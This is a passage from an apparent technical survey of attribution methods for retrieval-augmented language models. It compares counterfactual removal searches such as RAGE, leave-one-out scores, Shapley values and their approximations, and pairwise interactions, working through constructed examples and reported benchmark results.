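*RAGE Against the Machine* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024) searches for the smallest set of documents whose removal changes the answer, so k doesn't have to be chosen in advance. RAGE records the model's answer with all the documents present. It then removes each document alone, then each pair, then each set of three, generating a new answer each time, and stops when the answer changes. Before comparing two answers, it converts them to lowercase, removes punctuation and trims spaces.

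RAGE tests sets from smallest to largest, so the first set that changes the answer is as small as possible. Rorseth, Kargar and colleagues (2023) made the same argument in *CREDENCE* for an earlier tool, which looks for the fewest sentences whose deletion pushes a document out of the top search results.

Among sets of equal size, RAGE starts with those it estimates to be most relevant. The user can choose to base this estimate on the model's attention to the documents, summed over all layers, attention heads and tokens, or on the sum of the retrieval system's scores for them. A good estimate reduces the number of model runs. It cannot make the set RAGE finds smaller, but it can determine which set RAGE returns when several of the same size would change the answer. In *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025) mention the number of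 possible minimal changes as a drawback of this approach and propose if-then rules that hold for every combination of documents. RAGE also limits the number of tests, so it may stop without finding a set.

Suppose someone asks only whether it is sunny in Suvsambil, and the model answers "Yes" if it has d₁ or d₂ and "I don't know" otherwise. Removing any single document leaves the answer unchanged, so RAGE then tests pairs and finds that removing {d₁, d₂} changes it. If the answer were the longer "It is sunny and 25 degrees", removing d₃ alone would probably change it.

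RAGE can also search from the bottom up, starting with the answer the model gives without documents and looking for the smallest set of documents that, when kept, changes it to a target answer. For the yes-or-no question, keeping d₁ or d₂ alone is enough, so this search identifies only one copy of the fact, while removing documents identifies both. If the model already gives the target answer without documents, the bottom-up search has no answer to change.

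One of the paper's demonstrations shows the difference between the two directions. A user asks how many times the tennis player Novak Djokovic won a Player of the Year award between 2010 and 2019, and each document names the winner for one year. The model correctly answers five, and RAGE cites the documents for those five years. This looks like a bottom-up result, because removing any one of those documents should be enough to change the count.

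RAGE also searches for a change in document order that changes the answer, without removing any documents. It ranks the possible orders by their similarity to the original, using Kendall's tau. This is the number of document pairs that keep their relative order minus the number that reverse it, divided by the total number of pairs. Swapping two neighbours among ten documents reverses one of the 45 pairs, so tau is 43/45, or about 0.96. RAGE tests the most similar orders first and stops when the answer changes.

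In another demonstration, a user asked Llama 2 7B Chat who was the best tennis player among Djokovic, Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal. The documents ranked the three by different statistics, and the model chose Federer. The first document, which ranked players by match wins, appeared in every combination that produced this answer. But moving it from first place to second changed the answer to Djokovic, with all the documents still in the prompt. Leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and exhaustive removal would miss this effect if the documents stayed in their original order. The paper presents only a few such cases, so it does not show how often a small change of order changes the answer.

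### Changed answers and lower likelihoods

RAGE registers only whether the answer changes, whereas the removal drop measures how much the log-probability of the original answer falls. A removal that changes the answer can therefore produce a smaller drop than one that doesn't. Suppose the model always gives its most probable answer and assigns "Federer" a probability of 0.52 and "Djokovic" 0.48. If removing a document changes these to 0.49 and 0.51, the answer changes, but the log-probability of "Federer" falls by only 0.06. For another question, a removal might lower the probability of the original answer from 0.99 to 0.60, which is a drop of 0.50, more than eight times as large, but leaves the answer the same.

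A changed answer is easier to explain to a user, and it shows what the model would have written instead. The test also needs only the model's text, so it works with systems that do not reveal their probabilities, if RAGE orders the sets by retrieval score rather than attention. When no removal changes the answer, the model would have given it without any documents. Exhaustive search, by contrast, always returns a set of k documents, even if the largest drop is tiny.

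RAGE's string matching counts any change in wording as a different answer, so "Coco Gauff" and "Coco Gauff won the title" would not match. This is reasonable when answers are names or numbers, but not when they are whole paragraphs, where removing almost any document could alter a word. A yes-or-no result also cannot distinguish a document with no effect from one whose removal nearly changed the answer. The drop in likelihood is therefore better for comparing attribution methods that give graded scores, while RAGE's test suits someone who wants to know what it would take to get a different answer.

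In the table below, m is the size of the smallest set that RAGE finds. Each RAGE evaluation generates a new answer, while the other methods score the fixed target response.

| Reference | Question answered | Output | Evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | Which k documents, removed together, most reduce support for the answer? | One set of size k | C(n, k) + 1 |
| Leave-one-out | How much does support fall if only this document is missing? | One score per document | n + 1 |
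| Exact Shapley value | How much does this document add on average, over all orders of adding documents? | One score per document, with a sum of v(D) − v(∅) | 2ⁿ |
| RAGE, removing documents | What is the smallest removal that changes the answer? | A smallest set, if one exists | At most 1 + C(n, 1) + ... + C(n, m) |
| RAGE, keeping documents | What is the smallest set that produces the target answer? | A smallest set, if one exists | At most 2ⁿ |

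## How repeated and interdependent documents change the result

The weather example contains two copies of one fact, and searching pairs found both. Documents can also depend on each other in the opposite way, where neither is useful without the other. Exhaustive removal can then miss one of the two.

### Two documents that work only together

Suppose someone asks, "What is the weather in the capital of Suvsambil, and what currency does the country use?" Document e₁ names the capital, Savrak, and e₂ reports that it is sunny in Savrak. Document e₃ names the currency, and e₄ describes the mountains. In this made-up example, e₁ and e₂ together raise the utility by 12, but neither adds anything without the other. Document e₃ always adds 5, and e₄ adds nothing. With v(∅) = −20 as before, v(D) is again −3.

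Removing either e₁ or e₂ loses the whole 12, so the leave-one-out scores are (12, 12, 5, 0). When documents are added in random order, e₁ comes after e₂ half the time and adds 12. Otherwise it adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 6. The Shapley values are (6, 6, 5, 0), the same as with the duplicates.

The removal search at k = 2 compares six pairs:

| Set removed | Removal drop |
|---|---|
| {e₁, e₂} | 12 |
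| {e₁, e₃} | 17 |
| {e₂, e₃} | 17 |
| {e₁, e₄} | 12 |
| {e₂, e₄} | 12 |
| {e₃, e₄} | 5 |

The search returns e₃ with either e₁ or e₂. Once e₁ is gone, e₂ is useless, so removing e₂ as well has no further effect, while removing e₃, which gives the currency, does more damage. Either returned pair is one whose removal hurts the answer most, but it leaves out a document the answer needed. Using such a pair as the reference also penalises methods that find both e₁ and e₂. Leave-one-out and Shapley values both rank those two at the top, and both get a precision@2 of 1/2.

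The result is even less informative when all the other documents in the prompt are irrelevant. If there are eight of these, 17 of the 45 possible pairs include e₁, e₂ or both, and removing any of these 17 pairs causes the full drop of 12. Only one of them is {e₁, e₂}, so small fluctuations could easily make another pair's drop the largest.

### Removing documents and keeping them

A retention search looks for the k documents that give the highest utility when the prompt contains no other documents. It works well for dependent pairs but poorly for duplicates. The table compares the two examples, with gains measured relative to the empty prompt.

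| | d₁ and d₂ repeat a fact | e₁ and e₂ work only together |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out scores | (0, 0, 5, 0) | (12, 12, 5, 0) |
| Shapley values | (6, 6, 5, 0) | (6, 6, 5, 0) |
| Best pair to remove | d₁ and d₂ (drop of 12) | e₃ and either e₁ or e₂ (drop of 17) |
| Best pair to keep | d₃ and either d₁ or d₂ (gain of 17) | e₁ and e₂ (gain of 12) |

The weather example loses 12 only if both d₁ and d₂ are removed, while the capital example gains 12 only if both e₁ and e₂ are kept. Searching for documents to remove in one example is therefore the same calculation as searching for documents to keep in the other.

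This also explains why the Shapley values match. The Shapley value averages over all orders in which documents can join the prompt, and reversing each of these gives an order in which they leave it. A pair of duplicates therefore gets the same Shapley values as a dependent pair of the same worth. The leave-one-out scores differ between the two pairs, and running both searches would also distinguish them.

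### Measuring the interaction between two documents

A more direct way to tell these cases apart is to compare what two documents add together with what they add separately:

I(i, j) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

The next table gives the formula's results for three pairs of documents. The complementary documents supply separate parts of an answer, each worth 12. The leave-one-out column is calculated as if no other document in the prompt were relevant.

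| Relation | Gain from i alone | Gain from j alone | Gain from both | I(i, j) | Leave-one-out score of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 12 | 12 | 12 | −12 | 0 |
| Complementarity | 12 | 12 | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| Synergy | 0 | 0 | 12 | +12 | 12 |

The −12 for redundancy is the same correction that appeared when the weather example was split into simpler games. In *Shapley Context Pruning*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) give the formula for sets of any size, called the Harsanyi dividend. This dividend is the value that exists only when every member of a set is present. They also sketch a theory that arranges a context into a hierarchy, but it assumes that a document never becomes less valuable as others join it, which is false for duplicates.

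The interaction depends on the scale of v, although the optimal removal set does not. Suppose the probability of the whole response is 0.008 with neither document, 0.08 with either one and 0.8 with both. Each document multiplies the probability by ten, so the interaction is zero on the logarithmic scale. On the probability scale it is 0.8 − 0.08 − 0.08 + 0.008 = 0.648, which looks like synergy. Scoring whether the answer is complete also gives an interaction that looks like synergy, because a complete answer needs both parts.

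The interaction between two documents also depends on what else is in the prompt. If three documents contain the same fact, worth 12, any two of them have an interaction of −12 when the prompt is otherwise empty, but 0 when the third is already there. The Shapley interaction index averages over these cases and gives −6. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) describes a family of such indices that differ in how they weight the possible sets of other documents present. Sarpong and Commey cover another version, the Shapley–Taylor index, which reduces to ordinary Shapley values when limited to single documents.

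Computing interactions for long inputs requires approximation. According to *SPEX* (2025), earlier extensions of Shapley values to interactions could handle only about 20 inputs. The SPEX algorithm handles about 1,000 by assuming that few interactions matter. It reconstructed model outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score inputs individually, and the interactions it found on HotpotQA agreed with human annotations. *ProxySPEX* (2025) also identifies which combinations of inputs matter, but with less computation. Neither method is necessary for ten retrieved documents, because the 1,024 utilities used to compute exact Shapley values also determine every interaction.

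Sign conventions may differ between papers. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) uses positive values for redundancy and negative values for synergy, though it measures overlap between retrieval systems rather than documents.

### Tests on constructed cases

Nematov and colleagues tested attribution methods on all three relations in their third experiment. They used ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek to write 20 cases about fictional places and people for each relation, and checked them by hand. Each case had two key documents followed by eight unhelpful ones. They ran every query twice on Mistral-7B-Instruct, swapping the key documents the second time.

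Whichever duplicate came first consistently got the higher score. Nematov and colleagues call this position bias, but their example suggests another reading. One document says that the greeting in Blimpton "involves touching elbows", and the other calls it "the elbow-touch greeting". The model's answer used the wording of whichever document came first. Changing the order therefore changed the response being scored, and the first document had a real advantage in predicting text that resembled it. The higher score may then accurately measure that document's influence on the response. Scoring one fixed response under both orders would separate the two explanations.

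Nematov and colleagues report that every method found both complementary documents, matching the exhaustive search. The example they show is a weak test because the model could have written its answer from the question alone. The question asks what two functions a magical loom performs, and each document describes one. With the documents in either order, the model answered only that the loom "performs two functions", without naming either.

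They also claim that utility values cannot distinguish complementary documents from duplicates, because in both cases one document has a high utility and the other a slightly lower one. This is true of the documents' separate utilities, which are 12 and 12 in both rows of the interaction table, but not of their joint utility, which is 12 for two duplicates and 24 for two complementary documents. Computing exact Shapley values requires the joint utility anyway. Even without it, comparing a document's gain on its own with its leave-one-out score would be enough here, because the gain falls from 12 to 0 for duplicates and stays at 12 for complementary documents.

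The synergy cases required combining two facts. In one, document A says that Lyra Vael is the most popular actor on the planet Aethelon, and document B says that Lyra Vael earns about 50 million credits per project. The question asks for the salary of the most popular actor. All the methods scored B, which contains the salary, much higher than A, which identifies the actor. Swapping the documents made no difference, and the same gap appeared in averages over all the synergy cases for Qwen, Mistral and Llama models. Nematov and colleagues conclude that the methods undervalue the bridging document.

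If A and B were each useless without the other, their exact Shapley values would be equal by symmetry. The exact values differ, so the utilities must have been unequal. Teacher forcing is a likely reason. The target response names Lyra Vael before it gives her salary, so the name is already in the model's context when it scores the salary, and B alone is enough. Document A matters mainly for the name, which B also contains.

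In an invented example, document A alone raises the utility by 4, document B alone by 10, and both together by 12. The Shapley values are then 3 for A and 9 for B, and the interaction is −2, which indicates slight redundancy, even though a person would need both documents to justify the answer. Whether this undervalues A depends on the purpose of the scores. They could be right about what made the text probable and still mislead someone who wants to check the reasoning.

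### Removing one supporting document or both

In *CUE-R*, a study of real questions, Jain and Vedam (2026) removed, replaced or duplicated one retrieved passage at a time and had the model answer again. They gave Qwen-3 8B the top five passages for each of 200 HotpotQA questions. They preferred to alter a passage that the model reported using and that human annotators had marked as supporting the answer. The table also includes two runs of 100 questions each, one on 2WikiMultihopQA and one with GPT-5.2.

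| Share of answers correct | Original | Passage removed | Passage replaced | Passage duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3 8B | 0.585 | 0.285 | 0.270 | 0.585 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen-3 8B | 0.540 | 0.390 | 0.370 | 0.510 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-5.2 | 0.690 | 0.480 | 0.490 | 0.670 |

Replacing passages with related ones that did not support the answer did about as much harm as removing them, so the damage came mostly from losing the information, not from shortening the prompt. In a separate control, Qwen answered only 22% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without any passages.

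The duplication result is also a leave-one-out test of a repeated document, because deleting the added copy restores the original prompt. On HotpotQA, removing the only copy of a passage lowered Qwen's accuracy by 30 percentage points, while removing the extra copy did not lower it. The extra copy had small effects on which passages the model listed as used and on its stated confidence. In a check on 60 questions, these effects were larger when the copy came first or directly after the original than when it came last.

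Jain and Vedam then took 51 HotpotQA questions for which the retriever had returned at least two supporting passages, and removed two of those passages separately and together. They measured F1, the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Removing one passage lowered F1 by 0.205 on average, removing the other lowered it by 0.186, and removing both lowered it by 0.493.

The joint drop here is 0.102 larger than the sum of the separate drops, 0.391, which indicates redundancy rather than synergy, as they interpret it. When documents repeat each other, removing both causes a larger drop than the sum of the separate drops. When two documents work only together, removing both causes a smaller drop than that sum, as with e₁ and e₂, where the joint drop is 12 and the separate drops add up to 24.

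On average, removing both passages worsened the answer by only 0.046 more than the more harmful single removal, and it was worse in just 19.6% of cases. These figures imply that, on average, the more harmful removal worsened the answer by 0.447 and the other improved it by 0.056. So in many cases one passage probably mattered far more than the other.

The clearest evidence of redundancy comes from the 13.7% of questions (seven of 51) where neither single removal changed the answer but removing both made it wrong. Jain and Vedam call this a strong complementary pattern. In one of their examples, a question about a book series, the model answered correctly with either the article on *Animorphs* or the one on *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles* missing. Each article was therefore enough, perhaps with help from what the model already knew, although Jain and Vedam say the question required both. This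 model could substitute one passage for the other even though the dataset is meant to require combining facts.

### Removing every copy of a fact

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied repetition within long documents containing text, tables and charts. They found that for 19.5% of questions in a test sample from the MMLongBench-Doc benchmark, the document also stated a required fact outside the location marked as correct. In financial reports the rate was 54% (14 of 26 questions, including some from a development sample). An AI model did the annotation, and human reviewers who rechecked part of it found that it had missed some copies. Correcting for this would raise the 19.5% to roughly 30%.

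The researchers then covered the marked location and asked the question again. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct, for facts that also appeared elsewhere in the input.

| Model | Marked location covered | Every known copy covered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% |

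Between 41% and 56% of the answers survived the single removal but failed once every copy was removed. Covering random lines of the same area changed only 3.7% to 10.1% of answers. The difference was large for all four models, although the samples were small, with 25 to 32 answers per model, and some answers survived because the fact was still visible in a figure or logo.

Yuan and colleagues distinguish whether an answer needs a particular passage, whether it depends on a fact, and which copy of the fact the model read. Removing one passage tests whether the answer needs that passage, and removing every copy of the fact tests whether the answer depends on it. Neither test shows which copy the model read, so an optimal removal set of {d₁, d₂} cannot show it either.

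They also ran ContextCite on the text model. The marked passage scored about a third as much for facts with a copy as for facts without one. All the copies together scored about as much as a single passage that was the only source. ContextCite was dividing the credit among the copies, much as Shapley values give 6 to each of two weather reports.

Chen and colleagues compare Shapley values with leave-one-out scores in a constructed example. Ten sentences answer a question about the current dose of a painkiller and who issued it. Two sentences give the new dose and two name the official. These four sentences have leave-one-out scores between −0.1 and 0.1, but Shapley values between 0.5 and 0.8. A sentence stating that the old dose no longer applies, which no other sentence repeats, scores 1.2 and 1.3 on the two measures. The utilities come from a small network that they trained to give supporting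 sentences higher Shapley values than distractors, not from a language model's likelihoods, so the example illustrates the arithmetic more than the behaviour of RAG systems.

Shapley values and leave-one-out scores performed nearly equally on ordinary benchmarks. On HotpotQA, Shapley values ranked a supporting sentence above a distractor 78.4% of the time, and leave-one-out scores did so 77.9% of the time. On MS MARCO, a collection of search queries, both rates were 77.3%. Leave-one-out's weakness matters only where evidence repeats, so averaging over a benchmark with few repeats can hide it.

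### Grouping similar documents before removal

One way to handle duplicates is to find them in advance and remove them together. Saha Roy, Foltyn and colleagues (2025) do this in *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data*, with a system called RAGONITE. RAGONITE represents each of ten retrieved passages, lists or tables as a vector and groups those whose vectors are very close together, usually with at most two or three in a group. It then removes one group at a time, generates new answers, and gives the group more credit the less similar those answers are to the original.

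In the weather example, grouping d₁ with d₂ would give the group a removal drop of 12 without searching all the pairs. As with the removal search, the credit goes to the group as a whole.

Grouping improved measured accuracy only slightly. Over 364 questions, the highest-scoring item came from the correct page 79.9% of the time with grouping and 79.1% without, a difference of about three questions. Accuracy rose for answers found in lists (78.0% to 82.1%) and tables (76.2% to 77.6%), but fell for answers in passages (84.7% to 80.6%). This test is not very sensitive to redundancy because it checks only the source page of the top item, not whether the system found every copy.

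Grouping also assumes that similar text carries the same information. Koopman (2026) explains in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* that retrieval systems use similarity as a proxy because they cannot observe which documents will lead to a correct answer. "Weather in Savrak is sunny" and "Weather in Tentak is cloudy" have similar wording but report different facts. A chart and a sentence can also contain the same number but look nothing alike. In Yuan and colleagues' test sample, 16 of the 30 questions with copies had a copy in a different format.

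Yuan and colleagues' system searches for passages that might repeat a fact, then asks a model whether each one establishes the fact independently. Covering everything the system found had 78% of the effect of covering all the annotated copies. Covering every passage that contained the same key words or numbers removed the answer at least as often, but it hid three times as much of the document, and only 27% of the additional passages were real copies.

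Neither approach would put e₁ and e₂ in the same group, since one names a capital and the other reports the weather. Detecting that they depend on each other requires measuring the utility with each one present and absent.

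## Scoring approximate methods against exact references

Exact Shapley values for ten documents take 1,024 model evaluations per answer, so most practical methods estimate scores from far fewer. Nematov and colleagues tested four such methods with limits of 32, 64 and 100 evaluations, then compared their results with exact Shapley values and with the optimal removal sets. Kernel SHAP and ContextCite fit a linear model to the utilities of some document subsets, while truncated Monte Carlo Shapley and Beta Shapley average marginal contributions.

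### Fitting a linear model

A linear model predicts the utility of a subset as a constant plus one number for each document present:

g(S) = c + the sum of φᵢ over the documents in S

The fitted numbers φᵢ are the attribution scores. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced Kernel SHAP, which chooses the scores that minimise the squared error between g(S) and v(S), with each subset weighted by:

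π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

The weight is infinite for the empty prompt and the full prompt, so the model must match both exactly, and the scores add up to v(D) − v(∅). Lundberg and Lee proved that these weights recover exact Shapley values when the model is fitted to all the subsets, but in practice Kernel SHAP uses a sample of them.

With ten documents, a subset of one or nine documents has a weight of 0.1, about 70 times the weight of a subset of five. The 20 subsets of one or nine account for 39% of the total finite weight, and even a budget of 32 evaluations can cover all of them.

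ContextCite includes each source with probability 1/2, so most of its prompts contain about half the sources. It fits its linear model on the logit scale with LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the scores and so pushes small ones to exactly zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that this penalty lets the fit work with fewer ablations than there are sources, because a response usually depends on only a few sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to k log d, where k is the number of sources that matter and d is the total number. They used 32 ablations for the 98-sentence article about Antarctica. Sparsity helps less in a test where five of ten documents are relevant.

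ContextCite does not estimate Shapley values, even with unlimited ablations. If we ignore the penalty and the logit scale, an unweighted fit to all subsets gives each document its average marginal contribution, with every subset counted equally. In the weather example this happens to equal the Shapley values, (6, 6, 5, 0). But if three documents contain the same fact, worth 12, each has a Shapley value of 4, because it comes before the other two in a third of all orders. Its score in the unweighted fit is 3, because both other copies are missing from a quarter of all subsets.

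Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of fit on long contexts divided into sentences. Removing ContextCite's highest-scoring sentences lowered the log-probability of the response more than removing Kernel SHAP's did, especially with few ablations. Kernel SHAP probably does worse because it gives the most weight to prompts with almost all or almost none of the sentences, and removing one sentence out of a hundred usually changes the response very little.

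### Averaging marginal contributions

*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) introduced truncated Monte Carlo Shapley to value the examples used to train a model. Applied to documents, the method picks a random order, adds the documents one at a time, and records how much each one changes the utility. To save evaluations, it stops adding documents once the utility is close enough to v(D) and records zero for the rest. It repeats this for more orders and averages each document's changes. Chen and colleagues also sample random orders, and prove an error bound that holds for all passages at once with a chosen probability.

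The estimates converge slowly to the Shapley values. A budget of 32 evaluations allows about three full orders of ten documents. Suppose six irrelevant documents join the four in the weather example. In each order, whichever of d₁ and d₂ comes first gets 12 and the other gets 0. After three orders, their averages must be 12 and 0 or 8 and 4. One of them is therefore below d₃'s 5, so d₃ is always in the top two and precision@2 is 1/2. Exact Shapley values rank d₁ and d₂ highest, which gives a precision@2 of 1. Even with ten orders, both duplicates average above 5 only if each comes first exactly five times, which happens in about 25% of samples.

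Nematov and colleagues say the number of orders needed for high accuracy is |D|! times a constant. For ten documents, |D|! is over 3.6 million, whereas the exact calculation needs 1,024 evaluations. A few hundred orders would usually be enough for a good estimate, though by then the exact calculation would often take less computation.

A linear fit uses the same budget more efficiently because every utility helps determine all ten scores. In a sampled order, each utility affects only the scores of the document just added and the next one.

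The Shapley value gives equal weight to a document's contribution at every position in the order in which documents are added. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) lets these weights vary, using two parameters, α and β. When both equal 1, the result is the ordinary Shapley value. A larger α gives more weight to contributions to small sets, while a larger β gives more weight to contributions to large sets and moves the result towards the leave-one-out score. The method drops the efficiency axiom, so the scores need not add up to the total.

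Favouring small sets made sense for valuing training data. In datasets of 200 examples with 10% of the labels flipped, the flipped examples clearly contributed less than the others when added to small sets. For sets larger than about 150, the difference disappeared.

In the weather example, Beta Shapley gives d₁ and d₂ a score of 12 × α/(α + β) each, and always gives d₃ a score of 5. The scores are (9.6, 9.6, 5, 0) for α = 4 and β = 1, but (2.4, 2.4, 5, 0) for α = 1 and β = 4. Beta Shapley estimates Shapley values only if α and β both equal 1. Otherwise, more samples bring the estimate closer to a different quantity, although Nematov and colleagues describe the method as a more efficient way of sampling Shapley values.

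### Agreement with exact Shapley values

Nematov and colleagues used 100 queries from Natural Questions and 100 from BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions. Each query came with ten documents, five of them relevant. They tested Qwen 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 8B. An AI judge marked 64–72% of the models' answers correct on Natural Questions and 73–84% on BioASQ, but attribution explains the model's answer whether or not it is correct.

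Kernel SHAP came closest to the exact Shapley values, with ContextCite just behind. At 100 evaluations, both had a Pearson correlation above 0.95 with the exact values. Kendall's tau was above 0.7 on BioASQ and above 0.6 on Natural Questions. With ten documents, a tau of 0.6 means that 36 of the 45 document pairs are in the same order as in the exact ranking.

Nematov and colleagues say they computed the Pearson correlation from ranks, but the two results would then be inconsistent. For ten documents without ties, a rank correlation above 0.95 would imply a tau above 0.8. They probably computed the Pearson correlation from the scores themselves. In that case, the results make sense if the methods estimated the large scores accurately but misordered the documents with scores near zero. Most methods identified the top document more than 80% of the time.

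Patel and colleagues found the same weakness in Kendall's tau, which counts tiny scores, some below 0.001, as real differences in rank. When they set scores below 0.05 to zero and rescaled the rest, one correlation with exact Shapley values rose by 0.113.

Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley agreed less well than the linear fits but improved with more evaluations. Beta Shapley barely improved and sometimes got worse, as expected if it was converging to something other than the Shapley value.

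### Agreement with exhaustive search

The second experiment compared each method's top k documents with the optimal removal sets. The table gives precision@k, averaged over the three models. The four sampled methods had 100 evaluations.

| Method | NQ, k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | BioASQ, k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
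| Kernel SHAP | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| ContextCite | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Truncated Monte Carlo | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Beta Shapley | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Random choice | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

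Depending on the model, exact Shapley values scored between 0.70 and 0.80 on Natural Questions and between 0.78 and 0.82 on BioASQ. Leave-one-out scored lower, between 0.52 and 0.62 on Natural Questions and between 0.65 and 0.76 on BioASQ. Kernel SHAP and ContextCite roughly matched the scores of exact Shapley values with a tenth of the evaluations. Even with 32 evaluations, Kernel SHAP averaged 0.71 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.76 for exact Shapley values, and 0.76 on BioASQ, compared with 0.80.

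Choosing k of n documents at random gives an expected precision of k/n, so the last row rises to 0.50. Because the precision of exact Shapley values stays nearly constant, it falls relative to chance as k increases. On Natural Questions, it is 72% of the way from chance to a perfect score at k = 2, but only 53% at k = 5. The corresponding figures for leave-one-out are 50% and 20%. At k = 5, leave-one-out finds an average of three of the five documents, compared with 2.5 for random choice.

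Even k/n may be too low a baseline. If the optimal removal set contained only relevant documents, a method that recognised the five relevant documents but ranked them at random would have an expected precision of k/5, which is 0.4 at k = 2 and 1 at k = 5. Results for small k are therefore better evidence that a method can tell which relevant documents matter most.

ContextCite's best result, 0.82 for Llama at k = 2 on Natural Questions, is higher than the 0.79 for exact Shapley values. Chance explains part of the difference, since with 100 queries each figure probably has a standard error of about 0.03. But an approximation can also score systematically higher, because Shapley values are not designed to find the set of documents whose removal does the most damage.

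Suppose three documents repeat a fact worth 12 and a fourth document always adds 3.5. Each copy has a Shapley value of 4, so the copies rank above the fourth document. An unweighted linear fit gives each copy 3, so the fourth document ranks first. Which ranking is better depends on k, the number of documents removed. The linear fit is right at k = 1, because removing one copy loses nothing and removing the fourth document loses 3.5. The Shapley ranking is right at k = 3, because removing all three copies loses 12.

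Nematov and colleagues credit the additivity axiom for the good results of Kernel SHAP and ContextCite, but exact Shapley values also satisfy it, so additivity can't explain why the two methods match or beat them. In *Document Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the slides for a workshop talk, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues call the results decent but not optimal and attribute this to interactions between documents. The leave-one-out results support this explanation, because leave-one-out would score 1 (apart from exact ties) if the documents did not interact. But even a small interaction can decide a near-tie, so these results don't show how large the interactions were.

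When the optimal sets are not nested, no scoring method can reach an average precision of 1. It would be useful to know the highest achievable value, because a method scoring 0.77 might be close to it or far below. One could find this value from the same utilities by trying different rankings.

Better estimates of leave-one-out scores would not help much here, because even perfect estimates would only match the leave-one-out results in the table. Liaw and colleagues can estimate all of these scores with a proven error bound if the model's response to partial removals is smooth enough. They point out that fitted models such as ContextCite have no such guarantee.

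### MaxShapley

MaxShapley, the method that Patel and colleagues propose for paying publishers, avoids repeated removals altogether. They released it in December 2025 and later revised it. A language model splits the finished answer into key points, then scores how well each source supports each point, from 0 to 1. The utility of a set of sources I is:

U(I) = sum over key points j of wⱼ × (the highest score for point j among the sources in I)

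In their experiments, the weights wⱼ were equal. Only the best source counts for each point, so a second source that repeats the same information adds nothing.

This utility makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. Suppose three sources score 0.9, 0.6 and 0 on a key point. The first two both cover the range from 0 to 0.6, so they split it and get 0.3 each. Only the first covers the range from 0.6 to 0.9, so it gets the other 0.3. The Shapley values are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, which add up to the best score, 0.9. By the additivity axiom, a source's total is the weighted sum of its values for the separate points. Sorting the scores is the slowest step, so m sources take on the order of m log m operations per point, with no further model calls. Lundberg and Lee's earlier method for the same problem took on the order of m² operations.

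In the weather example, the key points would be the sunshine and the temperature, each worth half the credit. Documents d₁ and d₂ would share the half for sunshine and d₃ would get the half for temperature, giving (0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0). Dividing the earlier Shapley values by their total gives (0.35, 0.35, 0.29, 0), which ranks d₁ and d₂ above d₃. Both sets of Shapley values are exact, but they differ because MaxShapley weights the two facts equally, whereas the log-likelihood gave the sunshine more weight.

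Patel and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions from HotpotQA, 100 from MuSiQue, a similar dataset, and 95 from MS MARCO, with six sources per question. Two annotators relabelled the relevant sources by hand because the original labels were unreliable. The reference, FullShapley, generated a new answer from every subset of sources. A model then graded each answer, comparing it with a correct answer where the dataset had one.

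With GPT-4.1 nano, Kendall's tau between MaxShapley and FullShapley was above 0.5 on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, but moderate on MS MARCO (0.26 to 0.49 on the paper's scale). Kernel SHAP needed seven to nine times as many tokens as MaxShapley to reach the same correlation on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and four times as many on MS MARCO.

To measure agreement with the human labels, they took as many top-scoring sources as there were relevant ones and computed the Jaccard index, the number of sources in both sets divided by the number in either. They report that MaxShapley reached an index above 0.85 with less than 6% of the tokens FullShapley used. On MuSiQue, its index was 0.88 with 5.4% of the tokens, and Kernel SHAP needed 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality. Across all 2,417 answerable MuSiQue questions, many of which need more steps of reasoning, the average index was lower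 but still above 0.70.

A Jaccard index can't be compared directly with the precision figures above. For two sets of the same size, a precision of p corresponds to a Jaccard index of p/(2 − p), so finding half the documents gives a precision of 0.5 and a Jaccard index of 0.33. If two of six sources are relevant, picking two at random gives an average Jaccard index of 0.24.

MaxShapley agreed with the human labels better than FullShapley did on HotpotQA and MS MARCO. Patel and colleagues suggest that this is because the model's grades for whole answers are sensitive to wording. Another reason may be that the human labels record which sources support the answer, which MaxShapley scores directly. MaxShapley never tests whether the answer would have been different without a source, so a page still gets full credit for repeating information the model could have supplied without it. This seems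 reasonable for paying publishers, but it means that MaxShapley can't replace removal for measuring influence. It also can't represent two sources that are useful only together, because under its utility function, adding a source never makes another more valuable.

### Comparing the metrics

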